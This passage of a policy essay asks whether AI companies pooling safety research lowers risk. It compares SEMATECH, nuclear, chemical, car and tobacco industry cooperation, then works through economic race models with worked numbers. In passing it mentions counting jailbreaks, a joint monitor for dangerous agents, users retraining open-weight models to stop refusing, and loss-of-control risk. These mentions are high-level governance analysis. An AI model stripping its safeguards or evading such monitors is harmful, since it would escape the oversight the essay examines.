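VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap. But the largest improvement came in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started and, by Moore's account, was making little progress. American companies must have been improving for other reasons too.

Irwin and Klenow listed several other possible causes of the recovery. The dollar had fallen, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan had reduced foreign competition. And memory chips, in which Japanese companies were strongest, were becoming less important than microprocessors, which Intel had chosen to focus on. The industry's profits also began to recover in 1988, which seems too early for joint research to have been the cause.

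Moore thought SEMATECH had certainly played a part, but so had many other factors. He called it a very good investment for the government, because Intel by then paid more tax each quarter than the government had put into SEMATECH in total. But Intel's tax payments don't show how much of its success was due to SEMATECH.

There is better evidence that SEMATECH helped equipment suppliers. Motorola had expected to buy most of the equipment for a new factory abroad, but later planned to buy almost 80% of it from American companies. GAO attributed this change to SEMATECH's work with suppliers.

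### How AI safety differs

SEMATECH's members were all competing with Japanese companies, and excluding those companies helped the members catch up. The closest parallel in AI is the effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Most safety work, however, addresses dangers from the members' own models, and a badly protected model is dangerous whoever built it. Excluding a foreign developer from a safety body could therefore make everyone less safe, including the members.

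The gains from SEMATECH's work went largely to the companies that paid for it. Intel believed it saved $200–300 million through better production, while contributing about $17 million a year. By contrast, an AI company that prevents a catastrophe gets only a small part of the benefit.

The chip industry has been less enthusiastic about research with public benefits. Chipmakers use toxic compounds called PFAS, and had fully eliminated only one of them since 2000, according to *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), by the think tank IFP. Safer alternatives would benefit the whole industry and the public, so no single company has much incentive to develop them. IFP wanted a publicly funded research centre to take on the problem, and warned that the centre shouldn't simply follow the industry's existing plans. AI companies would probably be similarly keen to pool research that makes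 their products more reliable, and slower to pool research on rare disasters.

SEMATECH could measure its progress. It aimed to make circuit lines narrower, from 0.8 microns to 0.35 and beyond, and members could see on their own production lines whether a new machine produced fewer faulty chips. An AI company can count successful jailbreaks in a similar way, but not the disasters it has prevented. *Safetywashing* found that scores on many safety tests also rise simply because models become more capable. Because of these two problems, a joint safety body could fail for years before anyone noticed.

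Government money did more than pay for research. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the discussion at which Moore spoke, thought it unlikely that SEMATECH would have formed without the government, whose support made most companies feel they couldn't risk being left out. The money also came with conditions. Before providing funds in 1988, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, obtained promises of a detailed operating plan and more spending on outside research. GAO then reviewed SEMATECH every year and published named members' opinions of it, including complaints. Outsiders have no comparable reviews of the Frontier Model Forum.

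The Forum is also much smaller, with fiscal 2025 revenue equal to 1.5% of SEMATECH's usual annual budget, even before adjusting for inflation. It can't replace much of its members' safety research, so any savings must come mainly from the information they exchange. GAO also credited much of SEMATECH's success to senior executives who set research priorities and stepped in when projects fell behind. The Forum's directors, mostly policy staff, may have less influence over research.

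### What members did with the savings

Irwin and Klenow found that total research spending by SEMATECH's members fell. If that finding is right, the members didn't move the money they saved into other research. Some of it probably became profit. Members' profits as a share of sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to non-members', which is more than research savings alone could explain.

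AI companies would have more reason to spend the savings on the capability race, since many of the same researchers and computers can be used for safety or capability work. Total research spending might then stay the same while the share spent on safety shrank. A study like Irwin and Klenow's would miss this unless the companies reported their safety spending separately.

SEMATECH also helped the chip industry move faster. In 1992 a new chief executive, William Spencer, set out to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology from three years to two. Chipmakers and their suppliers drew up a shared roadmap of which technologies they would need and when, then stepped up research on whatever seemed likely to cause delays. The next generation arrived a year ahead of the 1994 roadmap's schedule, and the industry kept to the two-year cycle. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts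 of International R&D Coordination*, thought stronger global competition had also contributed.

The faster pace was expensive, but repeated calls to slow down and improve profits had gone unanswered by the time Flamm wrote. Any company that slowed down risked letting a rival reach the market first with better technology. This is a discouraging precedent for Hassabis's idea that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown in AI, because the chip companies didn't slow down even though they already had a joint body, a common timetable and a financial reason to do so.

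### If the subject were safety

Lower research spending benefited chipmakers if they learned as much as before. In AI safety, the benefit to the public would depend on how the companies used the savings. Suppose four companies each spend $10 million developing similar tests for dangerous abilities. Together, they could develop a better test for a total of $12 million and save $28 million. The public would be much safer if they spent the savings studying dangers that nobody was working on. If they trained larger models instead, the public would get a somewhat better test, but the AI race would also speed up.

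The sharing hypothesis assumes that each company aims for the same amount of effective research as before. That was reasonable for chips, because a company that did too little research lost its own money. But an AI company is likely to aim for too little safety research, since other people would bear most of the harm. Pooling would let it spend less to reach that amount, but wouldn't give it a reason to aim higher. The exception would be joint work that made further safety research more productive, as the shared preliminary work did in Flamm and Wang's argument.

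Duplication is also less wasteful in safety research than in chipmaking, because one company's tests may find problems that another's miss. If the companies replaced all their tests with a single joint set, they would save money but might all overlook the same flaw. They could more safely share the cost of the software that runs the tests and still design some tests separately.

A joint safety body could try to protect its members' own safety research by requiring them to do a minimum amount. SEMATECH set minimum dues but made no rule about members' own research. Such a rule would be harder to write for AI because a company could count work like RLHF as safety research even when its main purpose was to improve a product. The body would have to define safety research narrowly and have an outsider check the companies' figures.

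## What happened when other industries pooled safety work?

SEMATECH's members pooled research to make better chips. Nuclear, chemical, car and tobacco companies have pooled work on the harm their own businesses could do, which is closer to what AI companies are attempting. This seems to have gone well in nuclear power. Chemical companies in the joint programme did no better than those outside it. The carmakers and tobacco companies later faced courts and competition authorities.

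### Nuclear power: inspection by colleagues

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise one another's standards. Each had reason to fear that another accident, at any company's plant, would turn the public against them all. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees gave the first detailed account of what followed and judged it a surprising success for self-regulation.

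INPO puts pressure on a badly run plant in stages:

1. A team of inspectors, some of them borrowed from other nuclear companies, visits the plant and assesses it.
2. The heads of the other companies learn how the plant did, so a chief executive with a poor result has to face colleagues who could suffer for it.
3. If that fails, the company's insurance may be at risk, because the nuclear companies jointly own an insurer that takes account of INPO's view.
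4. As a last resort, INPO can pass its assessment to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has the power to close the plant.

King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had used the last step twice by the late 1990s, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The evidence on insurance is more anecdotal. A commenter on Devanney's newsletter recalled that INPO got a couple of chief executives fired by threatening to cancel a certification that their companies' insurance depended on. According to the commenter, the other companies' boards went along because they knew that a danger at one plant was a danger to all. A blog comment is a poor source for the details, but the account is plausible because companies that part-own an insurer don't want to pay for another owner's carelessness.

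Rees later called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", but critics doubted that it was doing much. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, quotes a senior commission official who complained in 1987 that the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a regulator that rarely acts can still frighten a company if INPO can direct the regulator's attention to a particular plant.

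It is hard to establish how much safer INPO made the plants. Every American company with a working nuclear plant joined, so there were no outsiders to compare them with, and the commission also tightened its own rules after 1979. The absence of a second Three Mile Island doesn't settle the matter either. According to a statement quoted by POGO, the commission itself estimated the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. If that was right, twenty years without one was about as likely as not.

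INPO also had advantages that an AI body would lack. For most of INPO's early history, American electricity companies had local monopolies and regulated prices, so a company that taught another how to run a reactor better did not lose customers to it. Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of nuclear plants with that of banks, credited INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. But they warned that changes in the electricity industry had created new conflicts between public safety and the companies' finances, and that safety regulation might have to change too. Like the nuclear companies, frontier AI companies are few and suffer from one another's accidents, but they have competed fiercely from the start.

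### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt.

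Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes listed practices but set no targets. One required the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, without giving an amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a form signed by the chief executive, which nobody had to check. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

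King and Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, could work without formal penalties. They used the annual emissions reports that American factories must file with the federal government if they handle more than a certain amount of listed toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

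They first had to make the plants comparable. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its danger, using the size of accidental spill that a company has to report:

weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable spill in pounds)

The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees, using data from plants in the same branch of the industry in the same year. A plant's score was positive if it emitted more than predicted and negative if it emitted less. They averaged these scores for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how much the average fell each year.

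Dirtier companies were more likely to join. So were larger companies, those with well-known names and those that made little besides chemicals, all of which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

After 1990, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The calculation allowed for how dirty each company was at the start, which matters because dirtier companies usually improved faster. A second comparison, of total weighted emissions, also covered the years before the programme. After the programme began, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points at non-members but by less than 2 points at members.

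The evidence does not show that Responsible Care made its members worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, such as more careful emissions reporting, they found no clear effect in either direction. That analysis relies on companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have already made the easy improvements. And the study measured routine emissions, not accidents, although an accident had prompted the programme. King and Lenox were more confident that Responsible Care had not made its members improve faster than non-members.

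One of their explanations was that membership worked as a smokescreen. A company that had signed the same code as DuPont looked much like DuPont to anyone who couldn't inspect its plants, so outside pressure moved to companies that hadn't signed. This would explain why non-members sped up. Membership could work this way because the programme was protecting the companies' reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing any pollution. Overfishing hurts fishermen directly, whereas pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through their reputation. Nash observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe.

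Researchers have mostly said that outside checks and penalties were missing. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already warned of the programme's collective action problems, in which each company gains if the others make the effort. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, listed three: bad performers join to hide, members shirk, and non-members free ride. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes use the threat of regulation, or pressure from campaign groups, to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Much of this comes from the same two researchers, so it doesn't independently confirm their study.

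The chemical industry eventually added some checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's spokesman responded to the research by citing a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King has written that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care.

The study was possible only because federal law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined an industry program. King and Lenox noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them, because no comparable figures exist for comparing the rate of dangerous incidents at Forum members with the rate at other developers.

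### American carmakers: a shared front on smog

In the 1950s and 1960s the US government encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust fumes, which caused about 60% of the country's air pollution. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over this work, alleging a conspiracy that went back to 1953. Time's *Autos* reported that the department agreed the companies had cooperated, but said they had done so to hold back pollution control.

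A technical exchange can slow technology down. Under a 1955 agreement, the carmakers licensed their pollution patents to one another, so a company that invented a good device couldn't keep it from its rivals and had less to gain from inventing one. A company might still want to fit the device early to please regulators or customers, but this would show regulators that the device worked, and they might then require it on everybody's cars. An agreement on when to install devices would remove that risk for the whole group.

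No court decided whether the carmakers had made such an agreement. A grand jury spent eighteen months on the evidence and returned no indictment. The companies then settled the civil case in October 1969 without admitting anything. Several states, cities and counties objected, because a trial or an admission would have helped them sue for damages. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected their objections in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), but arranged for the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence available to claimants with good cause. The Supreme Court upheld the decision.

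The settlement barred practices that the government thought were wrong. The companies could no longer share confidential information about emission controls or conspire to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed the limits on research. It allowed the companies to do lawful research together, but they still could not agree to delay an emission control device or to withhold their individual views from regulators. They also had to send the Justice Department a copy of certain agreements, including any that limited publicity about their research.

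The same document lists many pages of technical reports the companies exchanged in the two years before the settlement. Ford reported on ceramic reactors for exhaust systems, General Motors on a catalytic converter and Toyota on nitrogen oxides. The engineers were apparently doing real work. If the government's charge was true, the problem was what the companies agreed to alongside the research, including when they would use the results.

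AI companies could get into the same position. Suppose three of them jointly develop a monitor that catches dangerous agents but slows the product. If each company decides when to install it, the first to do so puts pressure on the others. If they instead agree that nobody will install it until all three are ready, the joint project may delay the safeguard by a year.

### European carmakers: the size of a tank

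Fifty years later, European carmakers committed a similar violation, and this time they admitted it. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can remove more of the pollutant, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

Between June 2009 and October 2014 the companies agreed on the size of the tanks and on how far a car should go between refills. They also told one another how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, concluded that they had chosen not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW about €372 million. Daimler had told the Commission about the cartel and so avoided a fine of roughly €727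 million, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?*

The Commission had never before fined companies purely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It dropped a second charge, about particle filters for petrol cars, because the evidence was insufficient. OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations* (2021) reported Volkswagen's objection that the companies had never put the talks into effect. The Commission treated the agreement as unlawful in itself, so this was no defence. The Commission therefore found that the companies had broken the law, but it did not measure any extra pollution or make a finding on whether the cars met emission standards.

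On the same day, the Commission's competition department wrote to the companies about eight other kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to pursue. This letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), is probably the most useful document in any of the five cases for people designing a joint safety body. It let the carmakers:

- develop a common software platform for dosing AdBlue, since each company adapted it to its own cars
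- concentrate their joint work on liquid systems, since each remained free to develop others
- use the same filler neck, so that any bottle or pump would fit any car
- write common quality requirements for parts, since these were minimums that a company could exceed
- discuss quality standards for AdBlue itself
- discuss how a car should warn its driver to refill
- plan a supply network, using only anonymous, combined figures on demand
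- prepare a common position on future laws, as long as they did not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market.

Two of the reasons come up repeatedly. The companies could work together on things that did not appear to affect how well the exhaust system cleaned, and on anything that left each of them free to do better. In AI, a shared scale for grading jailbreaks is much like the filler neck. An understanding to cap the share of risky requests each company blocks, because refusals annoy customers, would be much like the tank sizes.

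A later case suggests that trade bodies need watching as well. In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association a total of about €458 million for a cartel over the recycling of old cars. According to Reuters' *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025), the association had organised meetings for the cartel, which lasted fifteen years. As in the earlier European case, a participant exposed the cartel. Mercedes-Benz escaped a fine by reporting it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million*.

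### Tobacco: a research council as a defence

By the end of 1953, at least five published studies of patients had linked smoking with lung cancer. The main American cigarette companies responded by founding the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. It had a scientific director and a board of scientific advisers, and funded research on smoking and health. For decades, the companies could answer each new study by saying the question was open and they were funding work to resolve it.

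In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the tobacco industry's lobbying arm, described the industry's approach to his boss as a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The strategy also included encouraging scientific research.

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), the judge found that they had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers. They had jointly denied the link between smoking and disease in public while their own documents recognised it. She regarded the research council as a sophisticated public relations operation meant to deny the harm and reassure people. Her opinion also deals at length with the council's "special projects", which involved the companies' lawyers. Lawyers told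 scientists which research they should and should not do, according to a passage in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*. *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) reproduces another finding, that various companies had suppressed, concealed and terminated research to protect themselves from lawsuits and regulation.

However, Kessler found no proof that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less dangerous cigarettes, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Of the government's charges, this was the closest to those against the carmakers. An appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's history of tobacco litigation.

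Unlike the tobacco companies, AI companies openly acknowledge the danger. A closer parallel would be a joint fund that steered researchers away from questions whose answers could cost the companies money. Outsiders would find this harder to detect in AI than in tobacco, because safety can be a legitimate reason not to publish. A study of how models help with biological weapons may stay secret because it would help terrorists or because it would embarrass the company that built the model, and someone independent of the companies would have to read it to know which.

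### Features and outcomes

The table compares the five cases with the Forum. "Regulator behind it" means a public authority that could act on the joint body's findings. "Shared liability" means that members paid money for one another's accidents, in addition to any damage to their reputations.

| Joint work | Inspection | Sanctions | Regulator behind it | Published results | Shared liability | Outcome |
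|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, by peers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through insurance | Probably safer plants, but no comparison group |
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | No | Never expelled anyone | No | Emissions, because the law required it | No | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| US smog research | None known | None known | No | Some technical papers | No | Settled without a finding |
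| AdBlue meetings | None known | None known | No | No | No | Fines of €875 million |
| Tobacco research council | No | None known | No | Yes, selectively | No | Court found fraud |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | None known | No | Brief summaries | No | Not yet measured |

The Forum resembles Responsible Care more than INPO. Its members have written their own safety frameworks, as the chemical companies set their own targets, and nobody at the Forum checks whether they follow them. This lack of checks weakens the Forum's standards more than its warnings, because a company warned about a jailbreak usually wants to fix it anyway, whereas a chemical company had to spend money to cut its emissions.

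Some of the missing features exist elsewhere in AI. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring from the inside resembled an INPO inspection, and the auditors that six companies promised the White House could do similar work. The planned standards authority might eventually add penalties. The US government can already freeze a company's models, but unlike the nuclear regulator with INPO, it has no arrangement for acting on a joint body's findings. None of the plans includes a joint insurer for frontier AI companies. One would be interesting to try because it would give each company a financial reason to complain about a careless rival.

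Publication seems to matter less than who does the measuring. INPO kept its inspection reports confidential and still apparently got results. The tobacco council published annual reports, newsletters and press releases for decades. Two academics revealed Responsible Care's weakness by analysing figures the government had collected.

Five cases can't show which of these features made the difference. INPO had inspection, sanctions, a regulator and shared liability, while none of the others had more than one of these. Any one of the four might explain most of INPO's success, or the explanation might be something that isn't in the table, such as the lack of competition between electricity companies. The outcomes also differ in kind. King and Lenox measured pollution, the European Commission and Judge Kessler ruled on whether companies had broken the law, and Rees made a historian's judgement.

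These cases are also a skewed sample. Competition authorities and courts investigate when they suspect wrongdoing, so joint projects that went badly leave detailed records, while a useful but uneventful one may leave only its product, such as a standard filler neck. INPO, by contrast, became well known because its success surprised people. Even King and Lenox, who had data on thousands of plants, cautioned that they had studied only one programme.

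Responsible Care is only one case, but it is enough to refute the claim that voluntary codes always work. It followed a serious accident, its rules applied to every member, and the worried industry met constantly to discuss them, yet its members improved no faster than their competitors. Anyone who expects good intentions and peer pressure to make a voluntary AI code work needs to explain why AI companies would behave differently. The claim that a joint body with inspectors and penalties will succeed rests only on INPO.

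## Does pooling safety research reduce risk while the race goes on?

Pooling safety research probably lowers the risk from AI even while companies keep racing, though the companies are likely to give up some of the added safety to move faster. Most of the evidence comes from economic models. These can show when pooling helps and what could cancel the benefit, but their numbers are illustrative, not measured.

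### When rivals do more research together

Rivals that plan their research together don't always do more of it. The economists d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out when they do. They imagined two companies that sell the same product and do research to lower their costs, and used these symbols:

- a is the price at which nobody would buy the product, and b is how much the price falls with each extra unit the companies sell.
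- A is what it costs to make one unit before any research.
- x is the amount of research a company does. One unit of research lowers that company's cost per unit by 1.
- β (beta) is the spillover, between 0 and 1. If β is 0.8, research that lowers a company's own cost by $1 lowers its rival's by 80 cents.
- γ (gamma) sets how expensive research is. Doing x units costs γx²/2, so twice as much research costs four times as much.

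The companies first choose how much research to do and then compete for customers. If each chooses alone, each does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they choose together, to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

With a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2, the formulas give these amounts of research per company:

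| Spillover (β) | Choosing alone | Choosing together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 |

Pooling raises research when the spillover is above one half and lowers it when the spillover is below. When one company does more research, its rival's costs fall a little too, but the rival loses some sales because its competitor can now charge less. Above one half, the rival gains more than it loses. A company choosing alone ignores both effects on its rival, but two companies choosing together consider them, so they do more research if it benefits them both and less if it mainly moves customers from one to the other.

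Only part of this carries over to AI safety, where the case for pooling is stronger in one respect. A company whose models rarely help with bioweapons doesn't take many customers from its rivals, and it spares them the backlash an accident would bring. Companies that planned such research together would therefore have little reason to cut it, even if the spillover was small. The exception is safety work that also improves the product, as RLHF did.

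Other differences weaken the case. Companies that plan together consider the benefit to one another but not to the public, so they could double their safety research and still do far too little. In the economic model, lower costs also lead companies to sell more, which is good for customers. An AI company with safer models may similarly release more of them, or release them sooner, which would bring back some of the risk. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their analysis very partial.

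Joint research doesn't have to replace members' own research, although SEMATECH's members seem to have cut theirs somewhat. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* describes a later model in which companies do both at once. In the model, what companies learn from one another in the joint project also helps their separate research, so the two reinforce each other. With two companies, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and its share grows with the spillover.

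Some companies may still refuse to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) suggests that a law requiring AI companies to buy insurance from an insurer they own together would in effect make them all join a joint venture on safety research.

### The best research or the least careful developer?

The members' research protects people only if the developers that need it use it. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished two ways separate efforts can combine. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, so if one company publishes a reliable test for deceptive models, nobody needs the second-best test. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest effort counts, just as the lowest point of a sea wall determines whether the land behind it floods.

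Safety knowledge mostly follows the best-shot rule, but safety in practice is closer to the weakest-link rule, because a dangerous model can hurt people no matter who built it. Suppose four members of a joint body each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one developer outside it has a 10% chance. The total risk is 13.5%. If pooled research halves the risk at all four members, the total falls to 11.8%. Halving the outsider's risk instead would lower the total to 8.7%.

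The two rules also create different incentives. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicted that free riding would be worst under the best-shot rule and mildest under the weakest-link rule, and its experiments strongly confirmed this. Joint funding is therefore most useful for research, since each company would otherwise wait for another to do it. Under the weakest-link rule, a careless company harms itself as well as others, so it has its own reason to be careful. That reason is weaker in AI, where most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.

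Chinese developers are the most obvious outsiders, since they don't receive the Forum's warnings. If a Chinese company reaches a dangerous capability a year after the leaders, the members' research could still help by producing a defence during that year, but the company would have to be able to find out about it and be willing to use it.

Many of the safeguards that Forum members share would do little for open-weight models, which anyone can download, even if the developer adopted them all. A user can run such a model without the developer's filters and monitors, and can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. For these models, joint research would be more useful on tests that show when a model is too dangerous to release, and on training methods that leave out dangerous knowledge. Even these have limits, because a determined user may be able to teach the model what its developer left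 out.

But the least careful developer is sometimes a Forum member, as the 2026 test incidents at member companies showed. Better joint testing could have reduced that risk even if no developer outside the Forum took part.

How much outsiders matter also depends on which developers could cause a catastrophe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) considers one version of the race in which any developer can cause a disaster and another in which only the winner can. In the second version, a careless developer far behind the leaders adds little danger, so cooperation among the leaders addresses most of the risk. Loss of control over the most capable system probably fits the second version better. AI that helps people with hacking or bioweapons fits the first, since a model can be dangerous in these ways without being the best.

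### How racing wears down precautions

The best-known argument that racing itself makes AI more dangerous is a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on safety. The race works like this:

1. Each of n teams has a level of capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ (mu). When μ is large, skill matters more than taking risks.
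2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety.
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

How far teams cut their precautions depends partly on their enmity, e, which measures how much they mind losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, the risk of disaster is

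risk = 1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. Otherwise the risk is zero.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk is 80% for five teams and 50% for two. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technologies or discoveries and by merging into joint projects, though they did not model a joint safety body. Felstead argued that working together on safety research could help frontier companies avoid a race to the bottom. On this view, a body like the Forum could lower risk by building trust, even if its research was mediocre. Judging by the five-team example, however, a modest improvement in relations would leave most of the danger in place.

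A joint body may also tell its members how capable their rivals are, and in the model this can increase the risk. With two teams and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when both teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The Forum's agreement covers dangerous capabilities, so a warning sent through it could have this effect.

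Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. If a company can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a large lead before its rival reacts, which makes it harder for both companies to hold back.

The two models differ mainly in whether rivals can respond to each other. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so they can use what they learn about a rival only to judge how much safety they need to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep watching each other, so each can hold back on condition that the other does too. Frontier companies release AI models repeatedly and watch their rivals' releases closely, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. Still, a company that thinks it is about to gain a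 decisive lead might behave more like one of Armstrong's teams.

### Spending safety on speed

Risk compensation means using a safety gain to go faster or take more chances, so that part or all of the gain is lost. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates how the whole gain could be lost. In its hypothetical example, researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but the systems that companies deploy a few years later are just as risky as before.

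The explanation comes from a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and others, in which companies trade safety against performance. After the discovery, a company can keep the same performance with less risk, or accept more risk again for higher performance, which helps it beat its rivals. If all the companies choose higher performance, they can cancel out the whole reduction in risk. The discovery could even leave total risk higher than before, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

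In the same model, safety research most reliably reduces risk when companies are least careful. A reckless company already gets as much performance as it can, so it can't turn extra safety into speed, and a safety improvement lowers the risk. The exception is a discovery that also helps researchers push performance further, since even a reckless company could use that to speed up. A fairly careful company has been holding back some performance for safety. A small safety improvement may persuade it to hold back less, and only a very large one is sure to make it safer. The Forum's members say they are careful. If they are right, small improvements may achieve least at their companies.

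Pooling computing power could have a similar effect. Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computing power makes a race between identical competitors less safe if safety gets harder quickly enough as performance improves. In their example, the turning point comes when a 1% improvement in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 1%. If a joint body gave its members free computing power for safety research, they could move their own computers to capability work. Giving it to outside researchers, as Amazon does through the UK's Alignment Project, largely avoids this problem.

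An invented example shows how much extra speed it would take to cancel a safety gain. Suppose each new model that companies release has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they release 10 models over a certain period. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. Then pooled research lowers the risk per release to 1.2%. The total risk now depends on how many models the companies release in the same period:

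| Releases after pooling | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11.4% |
| 12 | 13.5% |
| 16 | 17.6% |
| 17 | 18.6% |

The total risk is still lower than before pooling with 16 releases, but higher with 17. The companies would have to release about two-thirds more models to cancel a 40% cut in the risk from each, so pooling could speed up the race noticeably and still reduce the total risk.

Only the releases that pooling causes should count against it, since AI companies have many other reasons to speed up. If they were going to release 17 models anyway, the risk without pooling would have been 29.1%, and pooling would have lowered it to 18.6%. But the example treats every release as equally dangerous. If each model is more capable and riskier than the last, fewer extra releases would cancel the benefit of pooling.

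Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how far companies might speed up. In the model, three companies compete for a commercial prize as AI goes from automating software work on AI to surpassing the best human scientists. All three face the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out everything they stand to gain. Each always uses 5% of its computing power for safety and decides how much to use for capability research. At full speed, each uses half for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

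Gan then made safety research more productive, which is what successful pooling would do:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if nobody speeds up | Computing power for capability research after companies adjust | Risk after companies adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% |

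The companies speed up because a month of delay now prevents less danger, while the prize for arriving early is unchanged. But the extra speed cancels only 26–34% of the safety gain. In the releases example, that is roughly like going from 10 to 12.

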